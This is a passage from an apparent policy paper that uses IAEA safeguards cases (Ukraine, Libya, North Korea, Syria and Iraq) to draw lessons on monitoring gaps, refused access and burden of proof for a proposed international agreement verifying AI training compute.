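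The glossary defines non-compliance separately, and its 2022 entry lacks the examples of obstruction that UNIDIR reproduced in 2020 from an older edition. The glossary has no legal status, so the change has no legal effect, but it fits the practice of first recording what inspectors cannot establish and considering blame later. The same glossary lists tampering with seals and cameras, and creating obstacles to access, among the methods a state might use to conceal a diversion, so inspectors do not simply assume an accident.

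### How long a gap may last

Re-verification is useful only if it comes in time, and the time available depends on the material. The Agency starts from the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It then estimates the conversion time, or how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The estimate assumes the state has already built and tested the necessary plants, and leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the device.

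Timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave a goal of one month for one significant quantity of high-enriched uranium. High-enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The traditional goals are three months for material in irradiated fuel and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

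| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | 1 year |

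If the only camera in a store of highly enriched uranium fails just after an inspection, inspectors have about a month to return and check the material. If the store holds natural uranium, they can probably wait for the annual count. If a fault causes the Agency to miss an inspection goal, it can give less assurance for that period, but the state has not broken a rule.

The goals are also compromises. A state with weapons-grade metal and a finished workshop could make the parts in ten days, well within the one-month goal, so even a system that meets its goals may detect some diversions too late to prevent them.

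A compute agreement could set similar goals for each site. With the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, and the assumptions used earlier for the dark data centre, a site with $N$ H100 chips would reach the limit in

$$t = \frac{10^{24}}{N \times 10^{15} \times 0.4}\ \text{seconds} \approx \frac{29{,}000}{N}\ \text{days}.$$

That is about three days for 10,000 chips, a month for 1,000 and a year for 80. The goal would need to be shorter than this for inspectors to notice before a run crossed the limit.

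Short gaps can add up, too. The Agency distinguishes "abrupt" diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity at once, from "protracted" diversion, in which it removes small amounts that total a significant quantity over an accounting period. A training run can also be done in stages, stopping and resuming from a saved copy. Ten seven-hour outages at the 10,000-chip site, each of which might look trivial, would together provide enough time to reach the limit. The agreement would therefore have to limit the total length of the gaps as well as the length of each one.

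### What the IAEA says when it cannot draw a conclusion

Each year the Agency's staff publish a safeguards statement with a conclusion, at one of several levels, for every state that has an agreement in force. For 2023, the staff concluded for 74 states that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities", which the Agency calls the broader conclusion. For another 107 they concluded only that "declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". The narrower conclusion is not an accusation. The staff used it because the Agency was still evaluating whether most of these states had any undeclared material, and the others had no Additional Protocol, which the broader conclusion requires.

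For 2024, IAEA staff drew no conclusion for 15 of 190 states, Nuclear Engineering International reports. A table by the Japanese research agency JAEA puts the 2023 figure for this group at zero. The change was due to the 15 states' outdated protocols, not to new suspicion about them. These small quantities protocols reduce safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. The original version, which the 15 states still used, suspends the state's duty to provide an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify there. The IAEA's Board decided in 2005 to replace that version. Almost two decades later, the IAEA announced that it was "no longer able to draw a safeguards conclusion" for states that had kept it.

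This wording closely resembles paragraph 19, but it comes from the staff, not the Board, and has no direct consequence. A compute agreement could make the same distinction, so that inspectors can honestly report that they do not know something without triggering a penalty.

### Ukraine

Russian troops occupied the Chornobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the full-scale invasion. On 4 March they occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, Europe's largest. By 9 March, the Agency had stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment at both sites.

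The Agency's remote systems also store data on site as a backup, so a broken link does not necessarily mean the record is lost. If the equipment keeps running, inspectors can later recover the images that never reached Vienna and use tamper indicators and cryptographic checks to find out whether anyone interfered with them. These checks matter a good deal when soldiers have controlled the building in the meantime.

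Russian troops left Chornobyl at the end of March 2022, and an IAEA team went there in late April, partly to repair the transmission system. At Zaporizhzhia, which remained occupied, the data link failed again on 30 May and came back on 12 June. The IAEA has kept staff at the plant since September 2022, so the IAEA no longer depends entirely on data links there.

The Agency did not accuse Ukraine of a breach over these losses, and the Board criticized Russia. But Russia is one of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the equipment was there to check Ukraine's commitments. The safeguards agreement with Ukraine therefore offered no obvious way to penalize the state responsible for the loss. A compute agreement would have the same problem if the attacker were not a party to it or had different obligations under it.

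Ukraine did face one accusation, in October 2022, when Russia alleged that it was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Ukraine invited inspectors, who found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity at the three places they visited. Ukraine was well placed to answer the allegation because it could still open these sites to them, which it could not do at Zaporizhzhia.

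In a statement to the Board on the safeguards report for 2025, the EU (2026) regretted that the Agency was again unable to draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine. Conditions outside Ukraine's control had prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material it had previously declared. The Agency still drew a safeguards conclusion for the year and found no indications of a proliferation concern.

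The same report was much harsher on Iran. The Agency could draw no conclusion about declared material at several facilities there, and the EU blamed Iran for a persistent lack of cooperation. Inspectors were unable to verify some declared material in both countries, but Ukraine was cooperating, and Iran's unverified material included high-enriched uranium. The different treatment may therefore reflect the danger of the material as well as the conduct of the state. The EU also supports Ukraine politically, so its wording is not neutral evidence of how the Agency would treat a less popular government.

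### Libya

In Ukraine the Agency mainly lost access and data, but in March 2023 its inspectors found that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were missing from a declared site in southern Libya. The drums held uranium concentrate, often called yellowcake, which is the form mines and ore-processing plants usually supply. The internationally recognized government in Tripoli did not control the area, and poor security had already led the Agency to postpone an inspection planned for 2022.

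Within days, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, who controlled eastern Libya and much of the south, said they had found the drums a few kilometres from the store. Inspectors returned later that month and accounted for most of the uranium.

The Agency tried to find out who had moved the drums and where they were, and it did not accuse Libya of diversion. The amount and form of the uranium help to explain this. The drums held about a quarter of a significant quantity, which is 10 tonnes for natural uranium, and anyone who wanted a weapon would still have had to purify and enrich it. Full inspection procedures also begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, and much yellowcake is not. It is hard to imagine the Agency reacting as calmly if 2.5 tonnes of high-enriched uranium had disappeared from the same store, whoever had taken it.

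### Whether the leniency was a rule or a matter of trust

Inspectors first respond to a broken seal by following general procedures. They check the material rather than infer diversion from the break alone, and they report to the state what they have resolved. Trusted and distrusted states are equally entitled to this. But the model safeguards agreement has no clause that excuses a state when an army or militia causes the loss. Once inspectors cannot get back to the material, the outcome depends on judgment.

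Trust has a formal role in that judgment. The Agency plans its inspections in each country around six "state-specific factors". One is how far the state cooperates, for example through timely reports and access for inspectors. Another is the Agency's past experience there, including recurring local conditions that make safeguards difficult. For states with the broader conclusion, the Agency can also inspect some facilities less often or less intensively. It describes the factors as objective and based on facts, but they do not specify how many months of lost access a cooperative state may have before the Board should act.

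Libya shows that a state can be given the benefit of the doubt without a clean record. Nineteen years after the Board found Libya non-compliant, the Agency did not treat the missing drums as a sign that the country had restarted its weapons programme. Libya had declared the uranium, and its government could not guard the site. The low risk from the material probably mattered as much as any trust in the authorities. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered, and neither involved a state using an accident to hide a violation.

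The more serious difficulty for an AI agreement is that this leniency relies heavily on inspectors being able to remeasure the material. They can accept that a forklift cut the wire because they can open the cask or scan it, but they have no similar way to check a finished computation.

After a monitoring gap, inspectors of AI compute would have to rely on stored records for much of what they can learn about uranium by re-measuring it. The monitoring devices could have a separate power supply and, like the IAEA's remote systems, keep signed logs on site when the network fails. An operator could then use the logs to show that it complied during a network outage, just as recovered images can fill a gap in the data the IAEA receives in Vienna.

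Inspectors could also control what leaves a data centre. At some nuclear facilities, an automated system compares the operator's declarations with data from the Agency's instruments before it clears an irreversible step, such as welding a spent-fuel canister shut. A data centre could similarly hold back large files, including finished models, until inspectors had reconciled the logs for the period when the files were made. After an outage, inspectors would then have something to examine, and an honest operator could show that no new model had left. The control would not reveal every forbidden run, and it would fail if the fault that caused the outage also disabled it.

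## Refused access in North Korea and Syria

Inspectors can usually go back and check the material after a power cut or a broken seal, but they can't if the state refuses them access. North Korea and Syria both kept inspectors out for years. In North Korea, inspectors lost the ability to verify several things between 1992 and 2002, and they had much better evidence about some than others.

### The plutonium samples of 1992

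North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and in May the government gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material. The list included about 100 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the fuel to extract the plutonium. North Korea said it had extracted plutonium at its unfinished Yongbyon reprocessing plant only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods from a small reactor nearby.

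North Korea cooperated at first. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) reports that when inspectors asked for samples of highly radioactive waste, technicians improvised a way to reach it, and some received excessive doses of radiation. Analysis of these and other samples revealed three discrepancies.

Inspectors had wiped surfaces inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly separated plutonium. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Since reprocessing removes the americium, the amount that has built up again shows how long ago someone separated the plutonium:

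$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{\,t/14.3} - 1,$$

where $t$ is the time in years. The ratio is about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. The wipes pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium left in the waste also had a different share of plutonium-240 from the separated product, although both supposedly came from the same rods. Finally, the fuel had spent more time under irradiation, or at higher power, than North Korea had declared.

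In a briefing to the Security Council, Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more of both somewhere, but the analysis could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. It was a few tens of grams at most if it came from an old research reactor, but it could be several kilograms, perhaps enough for a bomb, if it came from the newer reactor at Yongbyon.

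North Korea answered that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the Agency had misjudged how unevenly the reactor irradiated its fuel. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the results from the glove boxes. By late 1992 the Agency had strong evidence that the declaration was wrong, but could not tell how significant the error was.

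### The special inspection

The Agency hoped to settle the question by finding the waste, which is harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but according to Blix, producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so 8 kilograms would leave about 1,600.

Satellite pictures showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building beside the reprocessing plant. It had two storeys in early pictures but only one in later pictures, because earth piled around the lower floor hid it. Trenches, perhaps for pipes, had connected the building to the plant. The other site had the layout of an outdoor waste store, and in the autumn of 1992 North Korea was covering it with earth and planting trees and shrubs.

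Agency officials had visited the building that September, before they saw the pictures, and noticed only one storey with some military equipment inside. Access to another suspected site that same week let them conclude within a few days that it had nothing to do with nuclear work, and they dropped it.

On 9 February 1993 Blix formally asked for a special inspection, which paragraph 73 allows when a state's information is inadequate. It was the first such request for undeclared sites. North Korea refused because the sites were military and the Agency had used intelligence from another country. Blix replied that military use did not exempt a site, and offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets. In March North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean exercise and a "state of semi war" as reasons not to receive inspectors. Two days later it gave notice that it would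 leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Board had called the access essential and urgent on 25 February and asked Blix to report within a month. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) sets out the two findings the Board made on 1 April. The first was that North Korea was in non-compliance because it was denying inspectors the information and access they were entitled to. The second, under paragraph 19, was that the Agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place. The Board did not find that North Korea had diverted anything, so it did not have to decide between grams and kilograms. It could rely on letters in which the Agency had asked for access and North Korea had refused.

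On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal and began to claim a "unique status" under which it owed inspectors only "continuity of safeguards", meaning mainly the upkeep of seals and cameras. The Agency objected that it also needed regular inspections to keep track of the material. By December Blix was reporting that the remaining measures gave no meaningful assurance even about the declared plants.

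North Korea probably hid nothing during one of the monitoring gaps from this period. When inspectors returned to the reprocessing plant in March 1994, they learned that the cameras had not run continuously since February 1993, and they found broken seals. They took samples in March and May and measured gamma radiation around the plant. The results available by September, reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994), showed no sign that the plant had reprocessed recently irradiated fuel. Even in a state the Board had already found non-compliant, inspectors could still clear up a gap once they could take measurements.

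### How the unloading of the reactor destroyed evidence

The Agency also wanted to know whether the Yongbyon reactor still held its original fuel. North Korea said it did, apart from the damaged rods. But the reactor had shut down for roughly 70 days in 1989, long enough to remove perhaps half the fuel or more.

Albright estimates how much plutonium was at stake. A reactor of this kind makes about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so its yearly output is

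$$P \times C \times 365 \times 0.0009\ \text{kg},$$

where $P$ is its thermal power in megawatts and $C$ is the fraction of full output it achieved over the year. At 25 megawatts and 80 per cent, probably the most this reactor could manage, that makes 6.6 kilograms a year. In its early years it ran much less well. From the irradiation level in the 1992 samples, Albright calculated that the 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel that North Korea could have removed in 1989 contained 7 to 14 kilograms. Whether inspectors were looking for the plutonium of one or two bombs, or for none, depended on whether anyone had changed the fuel.

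The answer lay in how the rods were arranged. The reactor had 812 vertical channels with up to ten rods stacked in each, and held about 7,700 rods in all, each half a metre long. Neutrons are densest near the centre of the core, so a rod there releases energy several times faster than a rod near the edge. A laboratory can measure the total energy released per tonne of fuel, called the burn-up, from the isotopes in the rod. To a first approximation,

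$$\text{burn-up} = \text{yearly rate at the rod's position} \times \text{years in the reactor}.$$

Suppose the rate averaged 150 megawatt-days per tonne a year at the centre and 50 at the edge. A rod with a burn-up of 400 could have spent eight years at the edge, which would fit North Korea's account. It could also have spent two years and eight months at the centre, which would mean that someone had put it there long after 1986. Inspectors would need to know the rod's position to tell which was right. Neighbouring rods also help, because a replacement's burn-up would be too low compared with that of the old rods around it.

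The Agency therefore wanted to select a few hundred rods from chosen positions as they left the reactor and keep them apart under seal for later measurement. It had explained this to North Korea in February 1993, more than a year in advance.

On 12 May 1994 North Korea said that it had already begun unloading the fuel. It let inspectors watch the rest of the work but would not let them select rods. It had earlier said that unloading would take two months, but operators working around the clock with a newly delivered machine had removed almost half the fuel by 27 May. On 30 May the Security Council's president urged North Korea to keep later measurement possible, and the Agency offered three ways of doing so, none of which it considered unsafe or technically difficult. On 2 June the Agency announced that later measurement was no longer possible.

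North Korea denied that any evidence was lost. Pak (1994) wrote in *Letter dated 6 June 1994 from the Permanent Representative* that operators put 40 rods from four channels into each basket and recorded the channels, the rods' order and each basket's place in the storage pond. According to the letter, inspectors confirmed the records every day. The letter disputed Blix's earlier statements to the Board and the Security Council that operators' records were "unverifiable" and that nobody would be able to reconstruct how the rods had been arranged in the core.

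The Agency had the better argument, because a log made by the operator is useful only if the operator is honest, and that was in dispute. To hide the replacement in the example above, the operator would only have had to write "edge" beside a rod from the centre. North Korea had also said, without supplying operating records, that the reactor ran hotter on one side in its early years, so even the rate at each position was uncertain.

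Later access could not recover the lost evidence, even though the rods were still in the pond and the Agency was reasonably confident that nobody had diverted any. Inspectors could in principle have measured every rod, but they would still have had no independent record of where each had been in the reactor. A data centre could lose evidence in a similar way if an operator moved chips between racks and merged the log files before inspectors had copied them. Even if every log entry survived, nobody could show which chips had done which job.

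The letter also suggests a motive other than concealment. It claims that the dispute over the reactor's history would resolve itself "automatically" once North Korea's special status ended, which was a subject of its talks with the United States. Uncertainty about how much plutonium North Korea had produced gave it leverage in those talks, whatever the true amount. A state might refuse inspectors partly to preserve such leverage.

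On 10 June the Board found that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and suspended non-medical technical assistance, worth about $250,000 a year. North Korea left the IAEA three days later, though its safeguards agreement remained in force. The United States was seeking UN sanctions, which China and Japan resisted, when former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and restarted negotiations. Under the resulting Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant in return for a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons material. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

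### Seals and cameras in December 2002

The freeze kept the rods in the pond for eight years but did not bring inspectors closer to verifying North Korea's original 1992 declaration. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea and made no progress on the main issues, according to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). In 2000, the agency estimated that verifying the declaration would take three to four years of full cooperation.

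In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme. The consortium supplying North Korea with fuel oil under the framework then stopped deliveries. On 12 December North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze and asked it to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA wanted time to determine which devices the safeguards agreement required regardless of the freeze. North Korea answered that the freeze was a matter between it and Washington. A compute agreement that shared cameras or network taps with a separate bilateral deal would need to specify which devices stay if that deal ends.

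The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korea cut most of the seals and disabled equipment at the reactor on 21 December. On the 22nd it did the same at the pond, which held over 8,000 spent fuel rods by the Agency's count. It cut seals at the fuel plant on the 23rd and disabled the cameras at the reprocessing plant by the 24th. On the 27th it told the inspectors to leave. The last two were due to leave on 31 December, and the IAEA reported that they took the cut metal seals with them.

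North Korea was clearly responsible, because it had announced what it would do and inspectors were there when it happened. After that, the inspectors could no longer verify what happened to the rods. Albright had estimated in 1994 that the fuel held about 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, and that the plant might separate it in as little as three and a half months.

On 6 January 2003 the Board gave North Korea another chance and warned that it would otherwise be in further non-compliance. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty immediately. In a resolution of 12 February, the Board made both findings again and reported the case to the Security Council (IAEA, 2003). Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, spoke of "chronic non-compliance", according to PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003).

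North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, three years and eight months after that report, and the Security Council imposed sanctions for the test five days later. The test proved that North Korea was making weapons, but it didn't settle the question from 1992, because the plutonium could have come from the rods that inspectors had been watching until 2002.

### Syria

Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. In April 2008 the United States released photographs and said the building had been a nearly finished reactor for making plutonium, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this. By then it had cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site.

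Syria had never declared the site, so the Agency had no seals or cameras there to lose. Syria allowed one visit, in June 2008. The inspectors' samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium that did not match Syria's declared stocks. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles. The Agency thought this unlikely and asked to return, examine the debris, and visit three other places possibly linked to the building, but Syria refused.

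The Syrian case was third-party loss followed by refusal. Israel destroyed the building before any inspector saw it, for which Syria could not be blamed. But Syria removed what was left and then kept inspectors away from the debris, which was the best remaining evidence for its own account.

The Agency never requested a special inspection, although Goldschmidt had urged the Board in 2008 to press for access. In May 2011 its new Director General, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June the Board found Syria non-compliant for building it.

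The Board had relied on the refusal itself in North Korea's case, but in Syria's it relied on a judgment about what a building that no longer existed had contained. "Very likely" easily meets the balance of probabilities that Carlson proposes, but the Board was much more divided over Syria. In February 2003, after North Korea had cut the seals and expelled the inspectors, the Board adopted the resolution on North Korea by 31 votes to none, with two abstentions. The resolution on Syria passed by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions, and the Security Council took no action. Findlay attributes the growing number of abstentions partly to politics, including solidarity between Syria and Iran, and partly to more technical cases and more ambiguous evidence.

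Inspectors regained some access in 2024, while President Bashar al-Assad was still in power, and took samples at some of the other places they had asked to visit. In 2025 the Agency reported that samples from one of these places contained particles of processed uranium. Assad had fallen in December 2024, and the new government agreed to let inspectors into the suspected sites. In August 2026 inspectors visited Dair Alzour and a second location identified by the Syrian authorities. The Agency then confirmed that Dair Alzour had infrastructure "consistent with a nuclear reactor" and that Assad's government had failed to report nuclear material, facilities and activities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that the reactor was almost complete and could have produced material for weapons, according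 to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

So the Board's 2011 finding was correct. But the Agency also found around 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, or about seven significant quantities. Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, more than the 48 tonnes of fuel in the Yongbyon reactor before its unloading in 1994. The Board's finding concerned a destroyed building and did not help inspectors reach this uranium, which had remained outside safeguards for the 15 years since.

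### How much a refusal proves

In both countries, refusal was good evidence of concealment, largely because inspectors already had physical evidence when they asked for access. They had samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration, pictures of a waste store there being hidden under new trees, and uranium particles from Dair Alzour in Syria. They asked to see specific places, which an innocent state could have allowed with little harm to itself, and they offered to protect North Korea's military secrets. Refusal would be weaker evidence if inspectors had no such physical evidence or asked to search a whole military base.

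The findings did not produce the access that the Board wanted.

| Loss | Main formal responses | Time taken | Situation at the last response |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea refuses a special inspection, requested 9 February 1993 | Board's call for access, 25 February 1993; non-compliance and inability findings, 1 April | 16 days; 51 days | North Korea has given notice of leaving the treaty |
| North Korea reports that it is unloading the reactor, 12 May 1994 | Statement by the Security Council's president, 30 May 1994; Board's suspension of assistance, 10 June | 18 days; 29 days | The chance to select rods has been gone for eight days |
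| North Korea starts cutting seals, 21 December 2002 | Warning, 6 January 2003; both findings, 12 February | 16 days; 53 days | Inspectors have been gone for six weeks by the time of the findings |
| Syria refuses further visits after June 2008 | Non-compliance finding, 9 June 2011 | About 3 years | Syria has long since cleared the site |

A quick finding helps only if someone can act on it. In 1994 the Board and the Security Council both responded within weeks, which was fast for diplomacy but too slow here, because North Korea unloaded half the reactor's fuel in about two weeks. A finding of non-compliance would not have slowed the unloading. It might have helped to agree on a rule, before the reactor shut down, that North Korea could not start unloading without inspectors in place and a method for selecting rods.

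The findings were of some use. The Board's referrals supported the American push for sanctions in 1994, and the threat of sanctions may have helped bring about the freeze, which kept the spent fuel under observation for eight years. But North Korea gave up that fuel as part of a bargain, and it still did not open the waste sites. These cases also don't show how a state would respond to a serious automatic penalty, because the only penalty the Board itself imposed on North Korea cost it $250,000 a year.

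Such cases are also a biased sample, because they became famous when the suspicion proved right. Blix told the Security Council that errors in states' reports are common and that inspectors normally clear them up by looking more closely. Carlson likewise mentions less serious cases of undeclared material that the Agency's staff settled without involving the Board. Few people write histories of those. Suppose states refused access 100 times, 90 of the refusals ended within weeks and hid nothing, and eight of the other ten concealed a violation. Anyone who studied only the ten long refusals would conclude that 80 per cent of refusals conceal a violation, when the figure for all refusals is 8 per cent. The real numbers are unknown, but a compute agreement would have to deal with short refusals as well as long ones. Even a long and famous refusal can mislead. Iraq obstructed inspectors for years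 but turned out not to be hiding the weapons that other governments expected to find.

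## Iraq, where missing proof was taken for guilt

Iraq was hiding weapons programmes in 1991, which explains much of the distrust it met later. After it lost the Gulf War that year, the ceasefire terms required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq admitted to having chemical weapons and missiles but denied having a biological or nuclear weapons programme. In June it blocked inspectors at two sites and removed banned equipment, which the IAEA later recovered.

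This history comes from *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working paper by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectors who were in Iraq just before the 2003 war. UNMOVIC, led by former IAEA head Hans Blix, dealt with missiles, chemical weapons and biological weapons. Its predecessor, UNSCOM, did the same work from 1991 to 1998, and the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons throughout.

Iraq lied about its biological weapons for four years and disguised its main production plant, Al Hakam, as a civilian factory. It admitted making biological agents on 1 July 1995, only after UNSCOM had gathered overwhelming evidence, but still denied having put them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over boxes of documents from Kamal's chicken farm and declared that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with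 anthrax and botulinum toxin. Inspectors therefore had good reason not to take Iraq's word when it declared in 2002 that it had nothing left.

### Resolution 687 and the secret destruction of 1991

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* put the burden of proof on Iraq. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of every banned item, and then had to give the items up for destruction under international supervision. The ban on Iraqi exports would end only once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the required steps. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so the sanctions could continue even if inspectors found nothing.

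Putting the burden of proof on Iraq made sense because Iraq had started with a large arsenal and knew far better than any inspector where everything was. But the rule depended on Iraq keeping the evidence. Iraq later said that in early July 1991 Kamal had ordered the destruction of the weapons it had held back, and that its own people had destroyed bombs, warheads, missiles and bulk agents that summer without inspectors present. It also said it had destroyed most of the records.

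The Iraq Survey Group searched the country for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded in the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq’s WMD* (2004) that Saddam had decided to eliminate the existing stocks in the summer of 1991 to escape the sanctions. The pressure had therefore succeeded in getting the weapons destroyed. But Iraq destroyed them in secret, which violated the resolution's requirement for supervision and left Iraq unable to prove that it had disarmed.

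Iraq tried to make up for this by excavating the firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs. By 3 March 2003 it had recovered eight complete R-400 bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC thought this was unlikely to settle the matter, because different versions of the bomb had indistinguishable base plates and nobody knew how many Iraq had made. Iraq also offered to measure how much of the nerve agent VX remained where it had dumped it. UNMOVIC doubted that the measurement would be accurate enough, and pointed out that the issue was whether the VX had been pure and stable enough to store, which the quantity in the ground would not show.

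A state that secretly trained a forbidden AI model and later deleted it would find it even harder to clear itself than Iraq did, because a deleted file may not leave physical remains as a destroyed bomb does, and someone may have kept a copy. A compute agreement should require inspectors to be present when a state deletes a forbidden model, and it should treat a state that calls them in better than one that deletes the model without them.

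### The four years without inspectors

In the summer of 1998, UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq had put VX into missile warheads, contrary to its declarations. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq's government seems to have concluded that it would never satisfy the inspectors, and it ended full cooperation in August. A last attempt at cooperation failed in December. The inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraqi officials said that if they had to live with sanctions anyway, they would rather do so without inspections.

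By then the inspectors had accounted for most of what they were looking for. According to the Arms Control Association, a UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk" of the banned programmes had gone but important issues remained. The Council created UNMOVIC that December, but Iraq did not let it begin work until 27 November 2002.

UNMOVIC used Iraq's past record to estimate what it could have done in the meantime. Iraq had once needed only two years to build Al Hakam and produce over 27,000 litres of biological agent there. Like the estimate of $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the dark data centre, UNMOVIC's estimate shows roughly how bad the worst case could be, but it is not evidence that the worst case happened.

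For these years UNMOVIC had no leads, such as a declared stock or factory, and had to verify that nothing had happened. It wrote that the "onus is clearly on Iraq" to provide the information or give inspectors confidence in some other way. It asked for things like employment records, suppliers' names and private interviews with scientists, but acknowledged that even these might not make it fully certain.

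### Paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002 (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). In the resolution's first paragraph, the Council decided that Iraq was already in material breach, in particular because it had not cooperated with inspectors or completed the steps in Resolution 687. The Council then gave Iraq a "final opportunity to comply", starting with a full declaration within 30 days.

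Paragraph 4 of UN Security Council Resolution 1441 is the closest historical precedent for a rule that treats lost verifiability as a violation. It defined a "further material breach" as false statements or omissions in Iraq's declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with, and cooperate fully" in carrying out the resolution. Any such breach would be reported to the Council "for assessment".

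Lawyers could argue about the word "and". The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), an opinion from the US Justice Department, read it as "or", so that a false or incomplete declaration would be enough for a further breach. John Yoo signed the opinion on 7 December, the day Iraq delivered its declaration, which the office had not reviewed. He argued that otherwise Iraq could declare everything honestly, turn away all the inspectors and still not be in further breach. He also cited a UN press release that referred to "any false statement or omission", although the release is marked as not an official record.

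Yoo's conclusion is reasonable, partly for a reason the opinion does not give. Paragraph 3 required an accurate and complete declaration, so a false one would itself be a failure to comply and would arguably meet both conditions. The greater difficulty was establishing that a declaration was false. Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons, and whether that was true on the main point or a serious lie depended on whether it had any. Inspectors had gone to Iraq to find that out, and they could not apply this part of paragraph 4 until they had.

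It was also unclear who would decide whether Iraq was in material breach and whether that justified force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, told the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity" leading to force. The British ambassador said that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. But Negroponte added that nothing in the resolution stopped a member state from acting to defend itself or to enforce UN resolutions. Yoo's office had already advised that the President could determine whether Iraq was in material breach, and that the existing breaches authorized the United States to use force.

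### From a gap in the accounts to a hidden stock

UNMOVIC's working paper, finished on 6 March 2003, grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters. Many of the issues were essentially differences between two sets of figures.

The largest of these concerned chemical bombs. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had used 6,526 fewer of them in its 1980s war with Iran than it had declared. If the document was complete, thousands of bombs were unaccounted for. Iraq answered that the officer who compiled it in 1995 had left out three airbases, where the records had been destroyed in 1991. UNMOVIC was still reviewing this explanation.

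Iraq also could not account for about 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, or about 0.8 per cent of the some 70,000 shells it had filled with chemical agents, mainly mustard. Iraq said it had based its accounts on approximations, which is plausible for an army that had fired more than 54,000 of these shells in a long war. But mustard in such shells was still highly pure after 12 years, so UNMOVIC had reason to be concerned about even a few hundred.

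UNMOVIC drew its strongest conclusion about anthrax. Iraq had declared that it produced 8,445 litres in total, but UNMOVIC had information it considered credible that Iraq had possessed 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared, probably all anthrax. Two plants could have made that much in the first two weeks of 1991. They would have needed about 140 kilograms of yeast extract, and Iraq said that 167 kilograms had been lost or stolen. UNMOVIC also had information that Iraq had moved about 10,000 litres of anthrax away from Al Hakam during the war. Iraq said that it had destroyed its bulk agent at Al Hakam in July and August 1991, but UNMOVIC thought it improbable that Iraq would have brought the anthrax back when inspectors might have arrived there at any time. It concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "was not destroyed and may still exist".

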